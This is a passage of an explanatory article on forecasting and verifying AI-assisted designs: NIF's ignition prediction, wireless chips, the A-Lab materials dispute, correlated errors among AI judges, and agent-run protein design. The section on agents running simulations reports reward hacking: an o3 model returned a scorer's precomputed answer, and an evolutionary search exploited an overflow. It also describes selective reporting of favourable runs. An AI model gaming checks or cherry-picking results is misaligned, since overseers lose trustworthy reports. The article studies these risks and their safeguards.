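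The reassurance doesn't extend to unfamiliar designs, where fits that nearly agree close to the data can give very different predictions. If the tests cover values of x from 1 to 3 and the estimated discrepancy fades to zero beyond that range, the first fit predicts 20 at x = 10 and the second predicts 15.

### What a digital twin adds

A digital twin keeps making this kind of correction for as long as the object is in use. The US National Academies report *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2023) treats a two-way link between the object and its model as central to a twin. Measurements of the object update the model, and the model's predictions affect what people do with the object.

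For example, strain gauges might show that a wing bends 3 per cent more than its model predicts. The twin's software lowers the estimated stiffness, which shortens the predicted fatigue life, so the airline inspects the wing sooner. The inspection supplies more data, and each round can improve the predictions for that wing.

A model of an unbuilt aircraft is only a simulation until there are measurements from the real aircraft, though a company may call it a digital twin. For a new design, engineers can use the records from twins of older aircraft, which cover the loads that aircraft actually meet, how much nominally identical wings differ, and how far off the solver was for each one.

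The engineers then have to decide which of those errors would recur. The 3 per cent error may well recur in the next wing if it comes from a simplification in the solver, but it won't if it comes from one wing's unusually thin skin. A single twin can't show which is the cause, but twins of ten sister wings might, since an error that appears in all ten probably comes from the model or the design rather than from an accident in building one of them.

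### Predicting fusion ignition

Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory faced a similar problem with objects that are destroyed in a few billionths of a second. At the laboratory's National Ignition Facility (NIF), 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, which then emits X-rays. The X-rays blow off the outer surface of a diamond capsule about two millimetres wide, making it implode and compress the hydrogen fuel inside. Ignition means that fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. Researchers cannot make a twin of a capsule after it has been destroyed, but they can learn from earlier shots what tends to go wrong with capsules of the same design.

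For years, the simulations were too optimistic. According to *Analysis of NIF scaling using physics informed machine learning*, NIF carried out more than 120 experiments with frozen fuel layers over eight years without igniting one, and the neutron output was well below what researchers expected. Clark and colleagues (2016) analysed the shortfall in one 2012 shot, in work that Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023) reproduce in their slides for *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*. A simulation of a perfectly symmetric implosion gave 3.3 × 10¹⁶ neutrons, about 80 times the 4.2 × 10¹⁴ that the experiment produced. Their three-dimensional simulation, which included uneven X-rays, surface roughness and the thin membrane that holds the capsule in place, gave 6.0 × 10¹⁴, 43 per cent too many.

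Most of that gap therefore came from imperfections that the idealized simulation left out. Computers of the time could not simulate some of them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cracking the Fusion Code(s)* (2025) recounts that in 2007 the codes could not resolve the effect of the membrane. By 2014, the laboratory's solver HYDRA could, and its simulations showed that the membrane scarred the capsule. Designers changed the membrane to hold the capsule at the poles, and experiments confirmed the improvement HYDRA had predicted.

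In August 2021, a shot with 1.9 megajoules of laser energy produced a record 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy. Attempts to repeat it fell well short, with one producing only 0.4 megajoules. Herrmann (2023), in *Achieving Fusion Ignition on the National Ignition Facility*, traces the variation to three main causes: capsule defects that mixed unwanted material into the hot fuel, sideways drift of the fuel, and distortion of its shape. The repeats were disappointing but very useful for prediction, because they showed how much the results of one design varied.

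### How the prediction worked

The Livermore team had to turn a handful of shots into odds for a design that nobody had yet fired in its final form. Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues (2023), in *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments*, explain that NIF experiments are sparse and incompletely diagnosed, and vary randomly from shot to shot. Kustowski and colleagues' slides set out the method, which had five steps:

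1. The team trained a neural surrogate on about 30,000 simulations of the capsule. It had eight inputs, including the timing of the shock waves, the power and length of the X-ray pulse, the unevenness of the implosion and the amount of mixing. Its outputs included the number of neutrons and the fuel's temperature and radius.
2. For each past shot, they worked backwards from the measurements to the inputs that could have produced them.
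3. They combined the results from the 2021 record shot and its repeats into one distribution, which described how the inputs varied between shots of the same design.
4. They adapted the surrogate to the new design.
5. They drew many sets of inputs from the distribution, ran them through the adapted surrogate and counted how often ignition followed.

The second step used Bayesian inference. For inputs u and measurements z,

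p(u | z) ∝ p(z | u) × p(u)

where p(u) is how plausible the inputs were beforehand and p(z | u) is how well the simulated outputs for those inputs match the measurements. A program explores the plausible inputs by making a long series of small random changes and tending to keep those that improve the match. This takes around a million evaluations, far too many for HYDRA, so the surrogate was essential.

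The fourth step had a deadline. A new surrogate with eight inputs would normally need another 30,000 simulations, but the team could have as little as two weeks between receiving a design and making a prediction. They therefore ran a few dozen simulations of the new design, at carefully chosen inputs, and used transfer learning, which means they started from the old network and retrained it on the new runs. The probability was then

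P(ignition) = share of draws in which the predicted yield exceeds 2.05 megajoules

because 2.05 megajoules was the laser energy planned for the shot.

Kennedy and O'Hagan's method adds a correction to the solver's output, and that correction is specific to the designs on which it was measured. The Livermore team instead attributed the gap between simulation and experiment to inputs that nobody could observe directly, such as the amount of mixing. A thicker capsule may tolerate the same mixing much better. Running the inferred inputs through simulations of the new design takes that into account, while simply fitting a bell curve to the old yields would not.

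The weakness is that the inferred inputs will also absorb any mistake in the solver's equations. Suppose HYDRA predicts 2 megajoules for the old design and the experiment gives 1. If mixing caused the shortfall, a sturdier capsule could recover most of the loss. If HYDRA instead overpredicts by a factor of two, the sturdier capsule will also give half of what HYDRA predicts. With few shots and incomplete measurements, the two explanations may be hard to distinguish, and they imply very different chances of success for the next design.

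*Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion* (2021) describes an earlier Livermore method that learned the correction more directly. Researchers trained networks on simulations, then partly retrained them on real experiments so that the networks learned how the two differ. With this method, nobody has to identify the cause of the difference, but there is less reason to expect the correction to carry over to a design that fails in another way.

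The team finished its analysis of the new design in late November 2022. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* reports that the team put the probability of ignition at 50.2 per cent and projected a yield two to three times the 2021 record. The researchers showed the results to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. On December 5, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.15. Brian Spears, one of the researchers, recalled that the yield fell towards the upper end of the model's 50 per cent prediction range.

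HYDRA simulations had already given reason for optimism, predicting more than 2.5 times the yield of the previous shot, according to *Cracking the Fusion Code(s)*. If the previous shot was the September one, which produced 1.2 megajoules, the forecast was for more than 3 megajoules, enough for ignition. The surrogate and the statistics added an estimate of how likely the design was to work despite ordinary imperfections. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* puts the computation behind the published model at more than 30 million processor-hours, about as much as 490 of the DrivAerML car simulations. That is a lot of computation, but the alternative is full-scale shots, and Kustowski and colleagues put the number of those with deuterium and tritium fuel at about ten a year.

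### Why the published probabilities differ

Livermore's account gives 50.2 per cent, but Kustowski and colleagues' slides from November 2023 give 48 per cent. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) gives a probability greater than 70 per cent, which Gizmodo reports as 74 per cent.

The gap between 48 and 50.2 is too small to matter. If the team had used 1,000 random draws, for example, chance alone would move the result by about 1.6 percentage points. The gap between 50 and 74 does need an explanation. The abstract in *Science* describes the higher figure as a prediction made before the experiment, but an abstract for a talk at Imperial College London puts the probability at around 50 per cent a week before the shot, in line with Livermore's own article.

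The best available explanation comes from Gizmodo's interview with Kelli Humbird, who leads the Livermore group. The reporter paraphrases her as saying that later changes to the model's physics raised the accuracy of its predictions from 50 to 70 per cent. "Accuracy" is probably the wrong word, since a single shot can't yield an accuracy of 70 per cent, but the numbers match the two probabilities. The 74 per cent figure therefore seems to come from an improved model that the team applied to the December design after the shot, perhaps using only the data available before it.

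The new physics may well improve the model, but researchers who already know that a shot ignited may unintentionally favour changes that make ignition look more likely. The forecast should therefore be judged by the figure that existed on December 4, about 50 per cent.

The figures for the 2021 design differ by an even larger factor. Livermore's article gives it a 17.3 per cent chance of ignition and the slides give 7 per cent. Neither explains the difference. One possible cause is the assumed quality of the capsules. Herrmann's slides put the expected yield of the 2021 design at 1.1 ± 0.3 megajoules with capsules as good as the one in the record shot, but 0.5 ± 0.2 with the capsules available later. A prediction based on the better capsules would therefore be higher. Depending on which figure is used, the new design's chance of ignition was either three or seven times that of the old one.

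### What one success proves

A 50 per cent forecast can't fail on a single shot. If the capsule had fizzled, the team could have said, correctly, that they had given that result even odds. Ignition does count in the model's favour when compared with a rival forecast. Someone who thought the new design no better than the old one would have given ignition a 17.3 per cent chance, so the result favours the Livermore model over that sceptic by

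0.502 / 0.173 ≈ 2.9 to 1

The figures in the slides give a ratio of about 7 to 1. This is useful evidence but far from decisive, and the result favours the 74 per cent model over the 50 per cent model by only about 1.5 to 1. Humbird herself cautioned that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model".

It would take about 17 shots to distinguish a design with a 50 per cent chance of ignition from one with a 74 per cent chance by two standard errors, if only ignitions were counted. At ten full-scale shots a year, that would take well over a year with no change to the design, and Livermore changes its designs constantly. Yields carry more information than whether each shot ignited, so a careful comparison of predicted and measured yields could give an answer sooner.

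The design was also less novel than the result. Herrmann lists the changes from the 2021 shot as a capsule wall 6 micrometres thicker, 8 per cent more laser energy and better symmetry. The September 2022 shot already had the thicker wall and the extra energy, but it yielded just 1.2 megajoules because the implosion was badly distorted. According to Herrmann, the only change for December was to correct the symmetry. NIF had therefore fired a very similar design eleven weeks earlier. In the terms used for wings, the December design was a new combination of values for familiar parameters, the mildest kind of novelty.

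The fuel's behaviour had no precedent. No earlier shot at NIF had released more energy than the lasers delivered, and near the threshold of ignition small improvements have very large effects. Correcting the symmetry multiplied the yield by 2.6. HYDRA's equations had to describe a stronger burn than any measured there before, and the result is good evidence that they did so reasonably well. It is much weaker evidence that the same method would work for a capsule of a different shape or material, because the distribution of past defects might not apply to it.

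### How later shots compared

The model's record over many shots is a fairer test. Kustowski and colleagues state that later shots with 2.05 megajoules validated the predictions, and their slides plot the yields against the model's most probable region. Baker (2023), however, reports in *'We repeated ignition'* that the second ignition, in July 2023, came after months of near-misses.

Those near-misses are difficult to count against the model. Physics Today reports that the researchers deliberately used lower-quality capsules in several experiments earlier in 2023 to study how implosions fail, and such failures don't show that a forecast for good capsules was wrong. But excluding failures after the event could make almost any forecast look good, so the capsule's measured quality ought to go into the forecast before the shot.

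The table combines figures from Herrmann, the Polish plasma research institute IFPiLM, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). Gain is fusion energy divided by laser energy.

| Date of shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 8, 2021 | 1.9 | 1.35 | 0.7 |
| September 19, 2022 | 2.05 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| December 5, 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| July 30, 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
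| October 8, 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| October 30, 2023 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| April 7, 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

This is a selection and leaves out most of the failures, so it can't give a success rate. Power Technology reports ignition in four of six attempts. If each attempt had had a 50 per cent chance, four or more successes would occur about a third of the time, so this record is compatible with the original forecast. It is also compatible with 74 per cent. The attempts differed in laser energy and capsule quality, so the assumption that each had the same chance of success is doubtful.

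By late May 2025, NIF had achieved ignition eight times, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025). The July 2023 shot repeated the December 2022 attempt with a better capsule and produced 23 per cent more energy. This result supports the team's decision to model capsule defects explicitly and makes it unlikely that the first ignition was a fluke.

The record shot of April 2025 is perhaps the best illustration of why a single predicted yield isn't enough. It retested a design that had previously given 5 megajoules, and this time the yield was 8.6. The laboratory attributes the improvement to a higher-quality target and better delivery of the laser energy. A model that had reproduced the first result exactly would have been 42 per cent too low for the second.

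The Livermore team has proposed using this variation to choose between designs. In slides, Kustowski and colleagues compare candidates that NIF had not yet tested. They gave one an 83 per cent chance of ignition, with half of its predicted yields between 2.8 and 7.3 megajoules. A second, with less predicted variation from shot to shot, had a 93 per cent chance, with half of its predicted yields between 6.0 and 9.9 megajoules. These forecasts are bolder than the one from 2022 because a failure at 93 per cent would be strong evidence against the model. The record yield before April 2025 was 5.2 megajoules, so if NIF fired the second candidate before then, its yield fell below that range.

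AI is also beginning to propose the targets. In its 2026 report, the laboratory describes the Multi-Agent Design Assistant, in which a language model took a hand-drawn diagram of a capsule and a written request and prepared the input for a solver called MARBL. It then ran thousands of simulations to find a novel target design. The more such a design differs from the capsules NIF has already fired, the less the defects inferred in those capsules will help to predict its yield.

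### Wireless chips with unfamiliar layouts

A design that looks strange to a person can be easier to predict than a capsule six micrometres thicker than the last one. At Princeton University, Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues used a neural surrogate to design parts of wireless chips (*Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits*, 2024). These parts are metal patterns that split, combine or filter high-frequency signals. Engineers normally pick a standard shape, such as a coil, and adjust its dimensions.

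The Princeton team divided the available area into small squares and let each be either metal or empty. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares allows about 10¹²⁰ patterns, far too many to simulate. A network trained on electromagnetic simulations predicted how a pattern would pass and reflect signals, and a search used those predictions to find a suitable pattern within minutes. The resulting patterns look almost random. Sengupta said that people can't really understand them, but that they can work better than conventional layouts.

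The team then had circuits made, including wideband amplifiers, and measured them. The measurements broadly agreed with the simulations. Physical measurements are a more direct test than comparing a surrogate with its solver, because they can expose errors in both. These measurements also tested designs that an optimizer had selected, which are the most likely to depend on a surrogate's mistakes.

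The agreement should be better here than for a stalled wing because the equations for electric and magnetic fields in metal structures are well established and need nothing like a turbulence model. Chip factories also reproduce a drawn pattern precisely, so the inputs are well known. The model discrepancy and input error are therefore small. The main remaining error is the surrogate error, which engineers can catch by running a full electromagnetic simulation of the chosen pattern before they pay for a chip.

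The layouts may also be more like the network's training data than a person would expect. If the training patterns are made of the same squares, a random-looking layout may resemble them more than a neat spiral would. The network's success on these layouts therefore doesn't show that it could evaluate a chip with a new material or an extra layer of metal.

A few working chips can't provide a rate of false accepts either. A team that makes only a handful of circuits will tend to choose the ones it trusts most, and journals seldom publish the rest. Protein designers, by contrast, can test many candidates in the laboratory and report what share of them work. Sengupta himself has warned that the method has pitfalls that human designers still need to correct.

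### A failure in materials

A dispute over new materials shows what can happen when the solver leaves something out. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made dozens of new inorganic compounds that quantum-mechanical calculations had predicted would be stable. Neural networks that predict a material's stability are usually trained on such calculations.

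*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the laboratory's results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. In many cases, the calculations had assumed that each element occupies its own regular positions in the crystal. In the real samples, different elements probably shared positions at random, which would make the products disordered versions of known compounds.

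A surrogate trained on such calculations would have the same blind spot. More troublingly, the physical test did not reveal the problem at first either. The A-Lab's software analysed the X-ray patterns of the lab's products and classified many as successes. Leeman and colleagues found the error by reanalysing the same patterns. The automated analysis had fitted the predicted crystal to them without adequately considering a disordered one.

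## Using AI to verify AI-generated designs

The A-Lab used one automated system both to make its samples and to decide which had succeeded. Many AI design projects similarly use one network to propose a part and another to score it. Critics call this circular, arguing that the verifier tends to be wrong about the same designs as the generator. Many bad designs can pass such a check along with good ones, so a pass is weak evidence that a design is good.

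### How a generator and a verifier come to share errors

One reason a surrogate may miss a generator's errors is shared training data. Suppose a wing generator and a surrogate both learned only from simulations of wings that hadn't stalled. The generator may propose a wing that stalls, and the surrogate may pass it, because stalls were missing from both training sets. Switching the surrogate to a different kind of network wouldn't supply the missing examples.

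The generator and the verifier may also share weights. RFdiffusion, a widely used generator of new proteins, is a retrained version of RoseTTAFold, a network that predicts protein structures. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) describes a method that generates proteins directly from the weights of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's structure predictor. AlphaFold2 would almost certainly give those proteins high scores. Yet between 10 and 100 per cent of BindCraft's designs worked in the laboratory. BindCraft uses the large amount of accurate information about proteins in AlphaFold2's weights, so its designs can be good even when AlphaFold2's score does little to identify the ones that will fail.

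A verifier is less reliable when the generator learns from its scores or searches for high ones because, as with gradient search against a surrogate, this favours designs that the verifier wrongly scores highly. In NVIDIA's *Latent Generative Search unlocks de novo Design of Untapped Biomolecular Interactions* (2026), a structure predictor can supply the reward that determines which candidate proteins a search keeps. A verifier that misses 5 per cent of randomly chosen flawed designs might miss nearly all the flawed designs selected by a search for high scores.

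Finally, an AI agent may set up, run and report the simulation used to judge its own design. Even if the solver is sound, the result depends on the agent's choice of mesh, test conditions and stopping point, and on which runs it reports.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 5 per cent of flawed designs. The share that both miss is

joint miss rate = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each check and ρ is the correlation between their misses.

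| Correlation between misses | Flawed designs that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.75 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 5% |

When two checks each miss 5 per cent of flawed designs and their misses are independent, the second catches 19 out of 20 of the flawed designs that got past the first. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, it catches slightly fewer than half. Engineers can't detect this correlation by testing each check separately, since each misses 5 per cent either way. They need to count how many designs pass both checks in a set that a third source has shown to be flawed.

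Agreement between the checks is a poor guide, because accurate checks agree most of the time anyway. Two independent models that are each right on 90 per cent of questions will both be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they match on 82 per cent. A common measure, error consistency, removes this part:

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

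It is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that are always right and wrong together.

### Measured correlations between language models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They then had nine language models, which were not given the correct answers, mark the answers that 39 models gave to thousands of exam-style questions. Each of the nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this correlation arose because better models resemble good judges more closely, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

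This can distort a ranking enough to reverse it. Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from its own family, as 71 per cent correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67 per cent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 per cent.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. It also reports higher correlations among models that share a developer or a base architecture.

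*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested recent language models at choosing the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. Using models from different companies therefore added almost no independence, and the 0.5 in the worked example is plausible.

For n judges with equal accuracy and the same correlation ρ between every pair, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

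effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Six judges with a correlation of 0.42 are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, which matches the paper's result for its six leading models. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise this effective number above 1/0.42, or 2.4. The paper's effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8 with the addition of five open-weight models that were less accurate but made different mistakes. Adding a mediocre verifier can therefore be more useful than adding another excellent one, if the mediocre one's mistakes differ more from those of the existing judges.

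Changing the type of verifier doesn't always help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a different kind of AI, at grading work against written criteria. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these may not be errors, since the human graders who supplied the correct answers sometimes disagreed with each other.

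All these figures come from models that answer questions or grade text. Two aerodynamic surrogates could be more or less correlated. For physical designs, the best measurements come from biology.

### Proteins that AI designed and AI selected

A laboratory can make and test thousands of proteins at once, so protein designers know how often their AI verifiers are wrong. In a typical project, the designers want a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target protein. One network generates a shape that should fit the target, and another generates a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. A structure predictor then predicts from the sequence alone how the binder and target will fit together, with a confidence score. The designers keep the sequences whose predicted structure has a high confidence score and matches the intended one.

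Bennett, Coventry and colleagues (2023) showed in *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* that filtering designs by AlphaFold2's confidence works. They used Rosetta, a physics-based program, to design binders for four targets. For each target, they tested about 15,000 designs chosen by Rosetta's physical scores and about 5,000 chosen by AlphaFold2's confidence. For two targets, both groups contained designs that bound, but the AlphaFold2 group's success rate was 8 times as high for one target and 30 times as high for the other. For the remaining two targets, only the AlphaFold2 group contained any designs that bound.

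Even so, fewer than 1 per cent of the designs that passed the AI filter succeeded, and the rest were false accepts. The filter took about 30 seconds of graphics-processor time per design and passed about 2.3 per cent of them, so it used about 22 minutes for each design that passed.

AlphaFold2 probably helped so much because it worked differently from the generator. Bennett and colleagues looked back at about a million older designs and found that Rosetta's energy score for the binder alone hardly separated successes from failures. The designers had already used that score to choose the starting shapes, so nearly every design scored well.

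Neural networks now generate most of the designs too, and success rates are much higher. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, reports a test in which Anthropic's AI models ran whole projects as agents. They studied each target, chose a binding site, installed public design software, scored the results with three structure predictors and delivered a ranked list of 30 designs. Two outside laboratories measured the designs without knowing which model had made them or how it had ranked them. Of the 1,320 designs against 15 targets, 354 (27 per cent) bound, as did 49 per cent of the designs ranked first.

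The study also used average precision to measure how well the AI scores separated binders from the other designs. This is calculated by going down the ranked list, noting at each binder the share of designs so far that are binders, and averaging those shares. A random order would have given about 0.31 and a perfect one 1. The three predictors that the agents had used for selection reached 0.52, while seven others that had played no part in the ranking score reached 0.57. The gap is small, and seven predictors might beat three anyway, but one would expect a gap in this direction if selecting designs with the first three had made their scores less informative about the designs that remained.

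The scores were much less useful for predicting which targets the agents would fail on. None of the 90 designs against a bacterial protein called MBP bound, although a known binder tested alongside them did. The median scores for the three least successful targets, including MBP, were 0.68 to 0.70. The median for VEGF-A, a human growth factor, was 0.72, though 54 of 90 designs bound. If each design had independently had a 27 per cent chance of success, the chance of all 90 failing would have been less than one in a trillion. The designs against MBP evidently failed for shared reasons that the structure predictors did not detect, and ordering more designs of the same kind would probably have wasted money.

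OpenAI reported a lower success rate in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026). GPT-6.2, a general-purpose language model, designed the three-dimensional shapes of binders for five targets. Specialized networks then supplied the sequences and screened the candidates. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9 per cent) bound their targets, with at least one success for every target. The article compares this with 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, but the comparison is weak because success rates depend heavily on the target. In Anthropic's study they ranged from 0 to 80 per cent.

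On MotifBench, a test scored entirely by computer, 43.7 per cent of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model passed, compared with 27.8 per cent of RFdiffusion's. 凤凰网 notes that laboratory tests have not yet confirmed this result. OpenAI warned in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, an account of an earlier project, that computer-only evaluations of protein models are often of limited value.

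Reviews of past experiments suggest how to improve the filters. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* re-scored 3,766 tested designs for 15 targets with several structure predictors. The best single score used only the interface between the two proteins and had 1.4 times the average precision of a commonly used alternative. Adding physical measures, such as the estimated binding energy and how closely the two surfaces fit, improved the predictions further. These measures take little computation and provide partly independent evidence, because their errors differ from those of a neural network. *Beyond Structure and Affinity* (2026) finds that models that are trained on natural proteins and predict properties such as disorder and clumping capture information about success that structural scores miss.

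A structure predictor predicts the shape of one isolated molecule, so it does not directly test whether many copies in a tube will dissolve or clump together. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* (2026) collected 614 designs for single proteins, of which 269 met every laboratory criterion. About 65 per cent of the failures were insoluble or clumped together.

Binding is also only a proxy for usefulness. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* describes a competition in which teams designed binders for CD20, a protein on certain blood cells. The organizers built the binders into immune cells and measured whether the cells multiplied in response to CD20. Only 707 of 12,000 designs (6 per cent) had a significant effect, and the teams' success rates ranged from 0.6 to 38.4 per cent.

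### The A-Lab dispute

Protein designers sent their designs to a laboratory that had no part in creating them. The A-Lab, by contrast, used its own software to assess its products. In 2023, its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the A-Lab's materials were new, and they trace part of the problem to data. The A-Lab took its targets from a database of calculated crystals that contains no compounds with randomly mixed elements, so an ordered version of a known compound of that kind would look new. They think this happened with two thirds of the claimed successes.

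They add that a chemist who claims a new material must first try, and fail, to explain its X-ray pattern with known compounds or mixtures of them.

The A-Lab's developers replied in *Author Correction*, which Helix, a Northwestern University science magazine, dates to January 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that by "new" they meant new to the lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data. When they re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. Independent reviewers assessed this work.

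In the correction, the developers concede most of the dispute about novelty, because the A-Lab's software had checked a database rather than the whole chemical literature. The dispute about identification is harder to settle. If the developers are right, their software was correct in at least 90 per cent of the cases it called successes, a respectable rate for an automated verifier. But X-rays scatter from electrons, so two elements with similar numbers of electrons look nearly the same, and the pattern may not show whether they are ordered or mixed. In those cases, a person who carefully re-reads the pattern cannot tell either, and a different kind of measurement is needed.

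The same problem has come up with MatterGen, a newer system from Microsoft that generates new materials. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2026) argues that MatterGen predicted compounds already in its training data, and that such tools often misidentify known disordered materials as new ordered ones.

### Agents that run their own simulations

Language-model agents can now do much of the work of preparing a simulation. *Large Language Models for Automating Computational Fluid Dynamics (CFD)* (Zhu et al., 2026) reviews systems that build the geometry, set boundary conditions, generate the mesh and start the solver. It lists insufficient physical credibility among the main weaknesses.

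Early benchmarks mostly measured whether AI agents could operate simulation software. *FEABench* (Mudur et al., 2025) tested language models on physics and engineering problems using a commercial simulation package, and the best method produced executable commands 88 per cent of the time. Current models would surely do better. But a simulation can run without errors and still describe the wrong problem, for example if the agent fixes a beam at both ends when the real one is free at one end.

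Search programs were exploiting simulators long before language models existed. Lehman and colleagues collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, from the 1990s, an evolutionary algorithm searched for ways to brake a landing aircraft with as little force as possible. It found solutions that used so much force that the number overflowed and the program recorded it as zero. These solutions got perfect scores but would have destroyed the aircraft.

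Language models have done similar things with software tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model was asked to speed up a calculation and instead found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already computed. The task involved no physics, but an agent with access to a solver's files might find similar shortcuts.

An agent can also bias a result without exploiting a bug. Suppose there are ten defensible ways to set up a CFD simulation of a car, and the drag figures they produce have a standard deviation of 2 per cent. An agent that tries all ten and reports the lowest figure will make the car's drag look about 3 per cent lower than the average set-up would, even though every number in its report could be correct.

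As precautions, engineers can settle the set-up before the design exists and have someone other than the agent repeat the final run. WingBench uses the first precaution, since its agents submit wings to a CFD procedure that the benchmark's developers prepared. Anthropic's protein study used both in part. Its instructions prescribed a ranking score, but the agents could choose some settings and which part of the target to model, so their scores were not always comparable. Shanehsazzadeh therefore had every design rescored under one procedure.

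Anthropic also wrote the rule for combining the two laboratories' results, after both had reported. The rule gave 354 binders, whereas the laboratory that received all the designs had counted 336 on its own. The choice of rule barely affects the conclusion, and Anthropic published the data so that others can recompute it.

### Checks that break the circle

Using AI to check an AI-generated design is circular only to the extent that the checker's errors depend on the generator's errors. The same is true when a person generates the design. Engineers can therefore reduce the circularity by adding a check with a separate source of error, though each kind of check has its own drawbacks.

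Running an independent CFD solver on the winning design exposes the surrogate's error, but takes from about 30 processor-core-hours in WingBench to 61,000 for a DrivAerML car. The solver is not fully independent if the surrogate was trained on its output. The search may then have found a wing that exploits the solver's own weaknesses, such as a turbulence model that predicts too little drag in a certain kind of flow. A second solver with a different turbulence model would reduce this risk, but engineers would have to set up and run another simulation.

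A measurement withheld from the generator can reveal errors that every simulation shares. Someone has to build the object first, and it is easy to let the generator see the result by mistake. Shanehsazzadeh compared AI agents with the entries in six design competitions, but the agents' reading list included published results from four of them. On RBX1, a target from one of those four, 28 of the agents' 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries, but the agents had the advantage of knowing what had worked. The measurements of the agents' new designs were still independent, because nobody had made those proteins before.

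Withheld measurements also become a less reliable test when a team reuses them. If the team tries 100 versions of a generator against the same results and keeps the best, it has selected for those results and needs new ones for a fair test. The measurements themselves contain some error. The two laboratories in the Anthropic study used different methods and agreed on 89 per cent of the designs that both measured.

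A **proof checker** is a program that tests whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from fixed rules. Even an unreliable language model can write the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. Checking is fast, and most of the work is in stating the engineering requirement in exact mathematical terms and finding a proof. For complicated flows, nobody may be able to prove a bound tight enough to be useful. A person also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the engineers intended, since a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong requirement. Even if an AI system proved that the stress in a bracket stays below its limit under the equations of elasticity, the proof would assume a flawless bracket, and engineers would still have to inspect the real one for cracks.

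## Deciding what to accept, reject or test further

Engineers can judge a design by comparing the surrogate's prediction with a pass mark, such as a lift-to-drag ratio of at least 18 for a wing. An error, however large, changes the decision only if it puts the prediction on the wrong side of the mark. Even a tiny error can do this when the wing's true ratio is just below 18, and the wing is then wrongly accepted. The number of wrong decisions therefore depends on both the surrogate's accuracy and how many designs lie near the mark.

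### Small errors near the pass mark

The best measurements of this effect come from the search for new materials. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) introduced Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for models that predict whether a crystal is stable. A crystal's score is its energy relative to the lowest-energy combination of competing compounds with the same overall composition, in electronvolts (eV) per atom. The crystal passes as stable if its score is zero or below.

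The solver is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method. The test set contains about 215,000 hypothetical crystals, made by swapping elements in known ones. About 33,000 of them are stable according to DFT. More lie close to zero than anywhere else on the scale.

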